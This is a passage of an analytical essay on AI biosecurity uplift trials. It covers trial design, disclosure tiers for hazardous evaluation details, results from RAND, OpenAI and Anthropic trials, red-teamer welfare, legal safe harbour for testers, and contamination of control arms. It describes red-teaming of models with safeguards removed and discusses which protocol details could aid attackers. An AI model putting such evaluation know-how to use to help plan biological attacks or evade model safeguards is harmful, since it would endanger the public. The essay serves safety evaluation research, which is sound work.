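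The post treats money as a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can run a trial well. It puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so the cost of a trial is comparable to that of a leading benchmark. Most of a trial's costs are also fixed, and it is easy to give existing participants another model to use. But measuring each model's effect separately would require another arm of participants, and Active Site's arms were already too small.

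METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year while still testing every new model on benchmarks. The trials would show how well benchmark scores predict results with real people, which could help companies interpret the scores of models released between trials. If a trial found a problem, the company would tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. It would need to have those safeguards ready in advance, because they can take months to build.

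This works only if a company can reverse a release, so it fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. METR also rules it out where the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the wait for the next trial is too long.

The proposal is sensible, but two trials a year may not be enough. Almost six months passed between Active Site's last session and its paper, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. Each trial also gives only one comparison between benchmark scores and human results, so learning how the two vary together would take several trials. METR suggests another option, a continuous trial that adds participants as new models come out.

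An interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues suggested a cheaper method. Companies often release products in stages, so researchers could compare people who already have access with people who are still waiting. This would suit studies of office work much better than studies of weapons, where nobody can safely observe the outcome.

### Realistic conditions and expert users

Tight control also makes a trial less realistic. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the trial a landmark but objects that no real attacker would stay off forums and email. It proposes giving both arms every tool a real attacker would have, except that the control arm would get no AI. That comparison would be fair in principle, but a forum reply may now come from a chatbot, which would give the control arm AI help indirectly. Active Site's stricter rules largely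 avoided this, and only four of the 76 control participants reported using AI in its exit survey.

The essay's larger criticism is that the trial tested novices. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they will benefit from a better model before novices do. A warning based on uplift in novices may therefore come years late. The essay also notes that some past attackers were trained scientists, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

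A commenter on the essay estimated that if one American in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, there would be 300 such people, but at that rate only 0.2 of them would be among the country's roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. The essayist replied that experts still give the earlier signal. Both can be right, because the commenter was discussing who is most likely to attack, while the essayist was discussing when to raise the alarm.

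Experts are harder to study because they differ so much from one another. The essay suggests a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a matched task without it, with half of them starting with AI. Crossover trials in medicine usually include a break so that the first drug can wear off, but what an expert learns from a model does not wear off. Those who start with AI may do better on the later task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is. Balancing the order does not remove that problem.

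METR also wants trials with experts but expects them to be much harder to run. Success is difficult to define when the task is new research, and the work needs closer oversight because it could itself be dangerous. Under the guidelines, researchers are also supposed to put their materials, AI prompts and participant-level data in public repositories, but the files from a trial of expert weapons work could be useful to an attacker.

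## The case for restricting what is published

Under clinical-trial standards, researchers publish almost everything, which suits a trial of a blood-pressure drug. When the task being studied is a step towards a weapon, many AI developers and biosecurity specialists would instead withhold most details by default. They worry about information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information, and attention hazards, where merely pointing out that something is possible gives someone the idea.

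*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, sets out the developers' position most fully. The brief, which drew on discussions among the Forum's member companies, states that evaluators should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will create neither hazard.

| Audience | What evaluators may share |
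|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general methods, who took part, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as governments, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models, in-depth methods, detailed results, ways of enhancing the model |
| Only those who must act on it | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

The Forum would publish the methods of public benchmarks in full but keep the in-depth methods of uplift trials private or within trusted networks.

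### Why a trial is risky to describe

To run a trial on bioweapons, specialists have to break a dangerous project into steps, decide what counts as success at each one and record where people go wrong. In a virology trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, graders checked each participant's protocol for 18 errors, any of which would guarantee failure. An attacker could use that list to repair a bad plan. They could also learn from transcripts which prompts produced useful answers, and from a comparison of models which one to use. Published tasks also lose their value for later trials.

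Publication also can't be undone, whereas a company that withholds too much can release more later. Most readers have no use for the details, so the public loses little if a few independent specialists can see everything and report what they think of it.

The argument depends most on that last step, because the companies deciding what to withhold also want to sell the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, whose reporting standard is described below, point to Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and to Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years. A company with an awkward result can cite information hazards as a respectable reason for not publishing it.

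The Forum's brief also accepts that disclosure may depend on the results. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like an overall risk level. This makes sense for a single trial, but across many trials the public record would describe the reassuring studies in detail and the alarming ones in a line or two. Some of the experts the Forum consulted want more openness whenever a company claims its model lacks a capability, partly because there should then be less to hide.

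### The first trials, January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reports a RAND trial in which teams planned a biological attack. The main comparison covered 36 experts, students and novices, who had either the internet alone or the internet and one of two LLMs. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and all the plans had serious flaws. Participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial may have understated what the models could do without safeguards.

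RAND called the models only LLM A and LLM B. Withholding names protects the public when a model is unusually helpful to attackers, but neither of these was. The rule that the Forum wrote a year later lets evaluators name a model if it is already publicly available or if the results would not help anyone do harm, and RAND's models seem to meet both conditions. Because RAND left out the names, readers cannot compare its null result with results for the models' successors.

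OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Some in each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and graders scored everyone's answers on a ten-point scale.

| | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. Nobody else could repeat the trial, because OpenAI used a research-only version of the model with weaker safeguards, which outsiders could not obtain. But it did publish the group sizes, which help readers interpret the null result without telling an attacker anything useful. If half of each group had the model, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain was large, about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

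### Company trials since 2025

Most company trials now appear in model cards, also called system cards. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of seven AI companies, listed a trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study.

The Anthropic trial tested Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through two contracting firms, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic later explained that it released the model with stricter protections because it could no longer use its evaluations to confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic science background.

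Anthropic gave more detail about its trials of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April 2026. In the virology trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons or defence expertise to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours over three days. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included the 18 fatal errors.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average fatal errors |
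|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Another six biologists had only the internet. The trial had 28 human participants; the figure of 33 in circulation also counts the five runs in which the model worked alone. The reported average scores are 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. If these are fractions of the rubric's 96 points, they equal about 61 and 36 points.

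Anthropic calls the improvement over the internet-only group significant, but its text does not include a P value, a confidence interval or the name of the test. With groups of 12 and six, a trial can reliably detect only a very large difference, around one and a half standard deviations. Anthropic also does not say whether it assigned people to groups at random. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the average of 4.3 errors was well above the 1.8 that Anthropic would have considered notable.

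The card describes a second "uplift trial", in which ten biologists using Mythos Preview had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed. But Anthropic mentions no comparison group, only a judgment that the results were consistent with those of earlier models. Without a group working unaided, the exercise is closer to red-teaming than to a measurement of uplift.

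Since then, Anthropic's conclusions have become less certain. A model reaches its CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it could help expert-backed teams develop new ones with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In its *System Card* (2026), published that September, it also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

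The details of a trial hardly matter when a model is far below a threshold, but they may decide a close call. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's verdict but objects that it rests too heavily on subjective judgments, possibly from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological claims, although it gave third parties a near-final version of the model to assess other risks. Some of the Forum's experts want more openness when a developer claims, as Anthropic does here, that a model lacks a capability.

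Much of the other public evidence describes what models can do, but does not show how much a person would gain from using them. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026 with biological content filters off, and reported that the model beat all the human expert scores on tests of biological knowledge. The UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes models' growing ability to plan laboratory work, including the design of DNA constructs and protocols.

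### A day or a week?

Paskov and colleagues write that published trials often leave out key methods for safety reasons, and they give Anthropic's Claude 4 model card as an example. One person they interviewed complained that model cards do not show whether participants had a day or a week. The interviewee also could not always tell whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or an intensive planning exercise.

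The complaint about time limits no longer fits Anthropic well. The Claude 4 trial allowed up to two days, and the Mythos Preview card gives both the working hours and the number of days. Publishing these schedules helps readers interpret the table above, where biologists with the older Opus 4.5 made fewer fatal errors than those with Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that the Opus 4.5 group had four days for its 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three. An extra day to rest and think might explain some of the gap, as might chance in groups of ten. Without the schedules, a reader might conclude that the newer model was worse.

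Other basic facts are still missing, such as how Anthropic recruited and paid the biologists, and whether it checked that the internet-only group avoided AI. These matter as much as the time limit, because low effort in a control group inflates the measured uplift, while secret AI use reduces it. These details seem unlikely to help an attacker.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed attempt to settle what a company should disclose. It is a checklist of 28 items for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. A report earns one point for satisfying an item, half a point for meeting a stated minimum and nothing otherwise. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can score well if its report discloses the flaws.

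The standard covers benchmarks, but several of its items apply almost unchanged to uplift trials, especially those on human baselines, the scores people get on a test that is also given to a model. The right-hand column below compares these items with Anthropic's written account of the Mythos Preview virology trial.

| STREAM item | What it asks for | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1(ii) | The result that would show a dangerous capability, and when evaluators chose it | An average below 1.8 fatal errors would be notable; no word on when it chose this |
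| 2(iv) | Who graded the answers, how, and how far they agreed | A 96-point rubric; nothing about the graders |
| 3(i) and 3(ii) | The model version and its safeguards | An earlier version with safeguards removed |
| 5(i-a) | Number of people, qualifications and recruitment | 28 PhD-level biologists; nothing on recruitment |
| 5(i-b) | Human scores, their uncertainty and any differences in the test | Average errors and a warning about schedules; no uncertainty |
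| 5(i-c) | Time and resources; for full credit, also incentives, time actually spent and any problems with motivation or rule-keeping | 16 hours over three days, with search tools for the AI groups; nothing on the rest |

The items in the last category, interpretation, apply to any kind of evaluation. They cover what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion, whether the company registered this beforehand, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether the staff disagreed.

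McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting these items is not enough for an uplift trial. After interviewing people who had run such trials, they added provisional advice in an appendix. They advise researchers to explain how they chose the task and whether they consulted experts in the field. Researchers should also describe participants' age, education and experience with AI, and state which effects the trial was too small to detect. Finally, they should report any AI training they gave, what they did to keep the groups apart and notable cases where this failed.

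STREAM lets a company redact most of a sample question, provided that readers can still see how complex it is. The company can also withhold any sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the report.

The standard is also good evidence about which facts are safe to publish. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and changed or removed items that reviewers flagged as sensitive. They kept the items on time limits, recruitment, incentives and agreement between graders. A company that withholds its participants' pay because it considers publication too dangerous should therefore have to explain why.

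Nobody seems to have scored human trials this way yet. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), Reed and two co-authors applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they excluded uplift trials and red-teaming as outside its scope. For each item, they also recorded the best reporting by any of the companies. The same comparison would be useful for trials, because a company has a weaker excuse for omitting a detail that a competitor already publishes without apparent harm.

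### Letting some readers see more

People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues treated documentation as a question of how much detail to give to whom. One of them recommended advisory boards drawn from the relevant field, such as national security advisers for a trial on bioterrorism. Active Site used such a board. A board can stop researchers from publishing something dangerous, but it can also be too cautious, since its members might be blamed for a leak and get no credit for openness. A written rule that the board must justify each cut would help.

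Tiered access, where vetted readers see more than the public, depends on those readers being free to disagree. The LessWrong review cites SecureBio's assessment of an Anthropic risk report. SecureBio could see the non-public data and ask follow-up questions before publishing its conclusions. The review recommends the same kind of assessment for every major release.

Reviewers also need to examine the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers an Anthropic report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen. METR tried to mark where that evidence informed its conclusions. But it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out, so readers cannot learn from the review whether more could safely have been made public.

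The reasons for a redaction are easy to confuse. Anthropic explains in the public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it removed proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. Only the information that could help attackers is an information hazard. If companies gave the reason for each redaction, readers could tell which ones were made for safety and which were made to protect trade secrets.

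As an internal check, Anthropic also gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to company documents, code and Slack channels and asked it whether a draft risk report omitted or over-redacted anything, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model's review took 24 minutes and opened with an acknowledgement of the conflict of interest. This is a quick way to catch mistakes, but a company's own product cannot replace an outside reviewer.

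Outside teams can protect themselves by agreeing publication rights before they start. One of Paskov's interviewees recommended putting these rights in the contract, though the researchers note that a team that depends on a developer for access may have little power to negotiate. SecureBio follows published principles on independence and transparency, and has released reports separately from the developers whose models it tested. Agreements on publication should explicitly cover unfavourable results. Three studies discussed in the interviews were not expected to be published, and readers cannot know whether their results differed from those of the published studies.

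Another option is to delay publication. The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The same could apply to trial materials. There is less reason to withhold a transcript once its prompts no longer work, although a description of laboratory steps may stay dangerous for decades.

### When withholding is justified

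A company could justify withholding a detail by showing how it would help an attacker. The list of fatal errors in the virology trial clearly qualifies, because an attacker could use it to avoid those errors. The justification is weaker if the same information is easy to find elsewhere, and Anthropic notes that the task used a known, published protocol. But a list that gathers scattered warnings in one place can still save someone months of work.

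Researchers could test whether the details left out of a public report would be dangerous to publish. They could give one group of vetted specialists the public report and another the full version, then ask both to improve the same flawed but harmless protocol. If the second group did no better, the extra details were probably safe to release. Testing every paragraph this way would be too expensive, but a test could settle whether to publish whole categories of material, such as grading rubrics or transcripts.

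Evidence of real misuse would also strengthen the case for restricting publication. Anthropic published a 154-page report in September 2026 with cases in which scientists used its models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The Hindustan Times describes the findings more cautiously, as including research that could have supported such work. Either way, some people may try to use whatever help they can find, which supports safeguards on the models more directly than secrecy about trials. The case for secrecy would be stronger if a misuser were found to have copied prompts from a published evaluation, or to have switched to the model that a trial had found most helpful.

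The hardest details to decide on are those that would help both reviewers and attackers. For example, reviewers need to know the methods testers used to get better answers from a model so they can judge whether a company tested it properly, but an attacker could copy those methods. The Forum reports that many experts wanted the methods published but that there was no consensus, so it placed them in the middle tier. It suggests instead publishing the number of hours testers worked, which gives readers some idea of the effort without showing how to repeat it.

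## The case for putting red-teamers' welfare first

Testers who attack a model are exposed to whatever they get it to produce. Some researchers therefore study red-teaming as a kind of labour and argue that testers' welfare should limit what anyone asks of them. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare red-teaming with content moderation, the work of removing abusive posts from social media. They warn AI companies not to repeat the mistake of many platforms, which were slow to deal with the psychological toll on moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

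*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) treats psychological harm as an occupational hazard that employers must control, just as a fire service must supply protective gear. On that view, a test that injures the testers is unacceptable even if it finds many flaws.

The argument fits some uplift trials better than others. Participants who grow human cells in a dish don't have to imagine hurting anyone, but those who spend two days planning a biological attack, as in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, have to think like attackers. The evidence so far comes mainly from people who test models for hate speech, sexual content and other abuse.

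### Making the material instead of reviewing it

Unlike a content moderator, who looks at material that somebody else made and decides whether to remove it, a red-teamer helps to make the material. Gillespie and colleagues describe how the tester takes on the persona of, say, a harasser or a sex trafficker, invents a plan such a person might use, and judges how harmful the model's output is. Some testers do research first. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) interviewed one who read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers use language, then went through the material with the rest of the team.

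Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and expect it to cause a different kind of harm from passive viewing. They worry most about moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people violate their own moral code or fail to stop someone else from doing so. In *AURA*, the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. One tester liked working from a prepared list of prompts because someone else had written the words.

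Testers who belong to the group under attack have the further burden of prompting an AI for insults to people like themselves, reading each answer and deciding whether it is insulting enough to count.

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can harm testers even though the testers know that no real person suffers in the conversations. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress, even when she communicated only by text. This is decent evidence of short-term stress. For lasting harm, Pendse and colleagues cite research on soldiers who have killed and on slaughterhouse workers, but those comparisons are much weaker because the victims were real.

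Direct evidence on red-teamers' welfare is scarce. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a workshop proposal co-written by people leading red-teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft, said that few researchers, if any, had investigated red-teaming itself. *AURA* surveyed 67 content workers in mid-2023, but only nine were red-teamers, and five of those also did moderation or data labelling. Across the sample, people with more exposure to harmful content slept worse (correlation 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for unbroken hours per day). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale. The red-teamers handled such content for a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the full sample did so for 30 to 40.

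Pendse and colleagues base their claim that red-teamers are currently experiencing traumatic distress on this study and a newspaper essay by two red-teamers. Some red-teamers are clearly distressed, but nobody knows how many.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Concern for testers' welfare goes back several years. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic had 324 American crowdworkers try to "make the AI behave badly", and they produced 38,961 attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team first consulted people who had managed the safety of moderators. The team then gave workers specific warnings, let them choose topics within their own tolerance, and encouraged them to take breaks.

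The advisers also recommended paying people for their time, since quotas add stress. Anthropic paid the people who reviewed finished transcripts for their time, but it paid most of the attackers per set of five conversations.

Ganguli and colleagues write that red-teamers enjoyed the work, but their well-being survey covered only the reviewing task. It drew 49 responses from 15 people, who rated how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Attackers who disliked the task could leave. About 50 of those who stayed made 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 conversations each, and their cheerful comments are little evidence of why others stopped.

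### The KAIST study

The best measurements come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the South Korean university KAIST. Its 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and often assume that people who attended them are less able.

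In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a study of how the wording of instructions affects testers, participants had a 20-minute introduction and then 45 minutes to get a commercial chatbot to express prejudice against *jibangdae*. Their instructions were to "make AI say something harmful". Many drew on their own lives. One tutor had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked the chatbot to play such a parent gossiping after an interview. Participants judged 52 of their 82 attacks successful.

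They filled in the same psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task. The last two effect sizes in the table are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
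| Personal self-esteem | Fell slightly | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | Almost none | 0.08 | 0.708 |

The effect size here is the average change divided by how much the changes varied between people, so it measures how consistent a change was, not how many points people moved on the scale. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean about 17 of the 20 participants became more distressed. The fall in collective self-esteem is much less certain, because a P value of 0.049 is weak evidence when researchers test this many outcomes.

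Kim and colleagues conclude that personal self-esteem stayed stable, and suggest that participants protected themselves by seeing their pain as a contribution to others. They may be right, but a study of 20 people is usually too small to detect a fall as small as 0.27.

Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some took the chatbot's insults to reflect what society privately thinks, and one said, "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me." A participant whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot call people like him inferior.

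The benefits appear in the interviews but not in the questionnaires. Participants described pride in their skill, a more critical view of AI, and satisfaction at protecting others from the same prejudice. Most were keen to take part again, and 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. These are sincere reasons to value the work, but people who have just given two hours to a project may be inclined to tell its organisers it was worthwhile.

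The study had more protections than most red-teaming exercises. A certified counselling psychologist helped to design them.

- Of 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven who showed signs of trauma-related hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and told them where to find counselling.
- The advertisement warned of offensive content, and researchers explained the risks again before starting.
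- Anyone could stop at any time and still receive full pay. One person stopped ten minutes early.
- Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress throughout.
- After the task came a guided breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing, which presented discomfort as a normal response.
- Free counselling was available for the following week. Nobody reported lasting distress.

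Participants completed the second questionnaire before the breathing exercise and the debriefing, so their scores cannot show whether either helped. Kim and colleagues did not compare the protections or follow participants over the long term. They also had no comparison group, such as people testing a chatbot for prejudice against groups other than their own, so the distress may have come partly from reading abuse of any kind or from 45 minutes of hard mental work.

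### The proposed protections

A warning lets people decide whether to take part. Several workers in the *AURA* study had expected an easy job, and participants wanted to know beforehand what they would be doing, how it might affect them and what type of content it involved. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design such tasks, describes a field without standard workflows or clear guidance on warnings. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and Yang (2025) worked on better warnings with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of crowdwork platforms, and found tensions between protecting workers and meeting the needs of designers and platforms.

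Warnings help only people who are free to say no, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request. Opting out can also leave a gap in the test if everyone avoids the same topic. Organisers would then need to recruit people who can tolerate it, or accept the gap and report it.

The idea of limiting exposure comes from journalism, where reporters who handle images of war compare them to radiation, which does more harm as the dose rises. Moderators reduce their exposure by blurring pictures, removing colour or muting sound, but red-teamers who work with text still have to read it. Pendse and colleagues suggest rotating people between projects, mainly to keep the work from feeling futile, and rotation could also break up the exposure. Nobody has established a safe limit, and even the KAIST session, which was short by working standards, raised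 distress.

Actors have routines for leaving a role after a performance. They might think of the character as a separate person, or move to a different room to talk about how the part felt. For red-teamers, many of whom work remotely, Pendse and colleagues propose using a separate computer profile or chat application for the attacks, and talking regularly about what it was like to succeed at them. These measures are easy to adopt and seem sensible for someone who has spent the afternoon playing a white supremacist. However, the evidence for them comes from the theatre, and the paper cites no test of them on red-teamers.

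The evidence for peer support is somewhat better. In a survey of content moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Anthropic gave its transcript reviewers a shared Slack channel so they could talk to each other. Non-disclosure agreements can hinder such conversations, so here the welfare view conflicts directly with the case for secrecy. Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements may cover the flaws testers find but not how testers feel, so people from different companies could still meet to talk. Developers could remove the doubt by writing that exception into the contract.

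Companies advertise counselling more often than any other protection. In the same survey, moderators with access to mental health services were less distressed, but those who used them were not. The people in most distress are the most likely to seek counselling, so this does not show that it fails. All 67 workers in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support and 48 used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. One interviewee called the sessions a waste because the rules forbade talking about problems outside work. Moderators in other studies feared that counsellors would report to the employer, or feared traumatising the counsellor.

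Low use of counselling is therefore hard to interpret. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, and Gillespie and colleagues criticise the inference that such an event was safe because nobody used the therapists on call. Some people may not have wanted to be seen asking for help, though the lack of use does not show that anyone needed it.

Secure employment would make the other protections easier to use. Pendse and colleagues mention a contract moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see a psychiatrist. They propose an organisation, modelled on the American actors' union, to bargain for health insurance and paid time to recover. Contractors and crowdworkers probably need this most, but they are the hardest to study. Almost four-fifths of the people in the *AURA* survey were full-time employees.

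### Account bans and legal threats

Testers outside the AI companies can also get into trouble just for doing the work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading developers' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, so researchers risked bans or legal action. The terms barred them from bypassing the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that researchers whose accounts were suspended were not given good explanations or a proper process.

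In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. HackerOne (2026), a security company that works with outside testers, now offers a standard version for AI that sets out what an organisation authorises and what legal protection testers get.

The protection depends on whether the company whose model red-teamers are testing has adopted such a promise, and one company's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies. The parties may also disagree about what counts as good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guidance on security research, excludes extortion and advises researchers to ask first about borderline conduct, but much of a red-teamer's job may look borderline.

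People a developer hires to attack its model should already have permission, but participants in an independent study may not, and may never have read the terms of service. The KAIST participants attacked chatbots they already used, including ChatGPT and Gemini. If they used their own accounts, they could have been banned, and none of the protections that Kim and colleagues describe covers that risk. Researchers could avoid the problem by getting the developer's permission and supplying accounts for the study.

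### Willing testers, untested protections and automation

One objection is that many red-teamers like the work and chose it knowing what it involves. Strict limits could also exclude the people with the most relevant experience. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. If researchers excluded members of the group to protect them, outsiders would be left to judge what is insulting to the group.

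This is a good argument for letting people take part, but it does little to justify leaving them unprotected. The KAIST participants were eager and also distressed. Similarly, workplace safety rules don't usually let an employer remove the guard from a machine because the operator is happy to work without it.

The lack of evidence for particular protections is a more serious weakness. Most of the proposals come from other occupations, and a small circle of researchers produced much of the literature. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, for example, co-wrote the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, the paper by Pendse and colleagues, the *AURA* study, the workshop proposal and the work on warnings. Some protections, such as warnings, breaks and full pay for people who stop early, are modest enough to adopt anyway. Compulsory counselling or strict limits on hours would need better evidence.

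Researchers could run a randomised trial to test whether a routine for leaving the role reduces red-teamers' distress, as Kim and colleagues also recommend. All participants would do the same red-teaming task, and half would then go through the routine. With about 64 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in distress of half a standard deviation. It should measure distress again some weeks later, because a routine that improves mood for only ten minutes offers little protection.

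Automation could spare people this work altogether. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) showed that one model could write attacks that exposed another's offensive remarks about groups of people and leaks of private training data. The paper presented the method as one of many tools developers would need. Models have improved greatly since 2024, when Gillespie and colleagues doubted that machines would ever fully take over the contested human judgments in red-teaming.

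Their other reply, which does not depend on what models can do, is that automation can make any people who remain in the process harder to see, and companies may then spend less on looking after them. Pendse and colleagues add that the remaining work could be worse, because people would get the strange and extreme cases that automated attacks miss. A company that automates most of its red-teaming could therefore cut the total hours of exposure while increasing the harm to each remaining tester. To show that this has not happened, the company would have to report how many people still do the work, for how long and on what material.

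## Whether control participants stay away from AI

People who hold the four views on how to run a trial disagree first about how far participants can be trusted to follow the rules. A control arm is useful only if its participants go without AI, but AI is free, on their phones and at the top of their search results. One expert told Paskov and colleagues to expect far more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group usually cannot get the drug. Those who favour trust reply that most paid adults do as they are asked, while those who favour clinical standards would rather block the tools.

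### Contamination and spillover

Contamination happens when control participants use AI. Some do it deliberately, by asking ChatGPT on their own phone during a break or at home the night before a session. Others do it by accident, because search engines show AI summaries above the results, and word processors, code editors and browsers now have built-in AI assistants. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a control participant who forgot to switch Google to its "Web" tab would have seen an AI answer.

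Spillover happens when AI's help reaches control participants through somebody else. A friend in the AI arm might mention which reagent worked, or a control participant might copy the technique of someone at the next bench. People who alternate between conditions can also carry over what they learned from a model. Paskov and colleagues expect the most spillover in close groups such as classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. They also point out a trade-off, since longer and more realistic studies give both problems more time to develop.

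Control participants may use AI themselves or hear AI advice from participants who have access to it. Blocking AI websites doesn't stop participants from talking to each other, so the two problems need different remedies. Both usually raise control scores and so hide uplift, unless the advice is bad. Bad advice was common in the DNA assembly task of the Active Site trial and would have hurt any control participant who received it.

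### How much secret use shrinks the gap

Suppose 40% of people succeed at a task with AI and 20% succeed without it. Suppose also that 15% of control participants secretly use AI and gain as much from it as the AI group does.

1. The 85% who keep the rules add 0.85 × 20 = 17 points to the control arm's success rate.
2. The 15% who break them add 0.15 × 40 = 6 points.
3. The control arm scores 23%, so the measured gap is 17 points instead of 20.

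The table repeats the calculation for other levels of cheating. The last column shows how many people each arm would need for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using the standard formula and a two-sided test at 0.05.

| Controls secretly using AI | Control score | Measured gap | Risk ratio | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20 points | 2.00 | 79 |
| 5% | 21% | 19 points | 1.90 | 89 |
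| 15% | 23% | 17 points | 1.74 | 114 |
| 30% | 26% | 14 points | 1.54 | 174 |
| 50% | 30% | 10 points | 1.33 | 354 |

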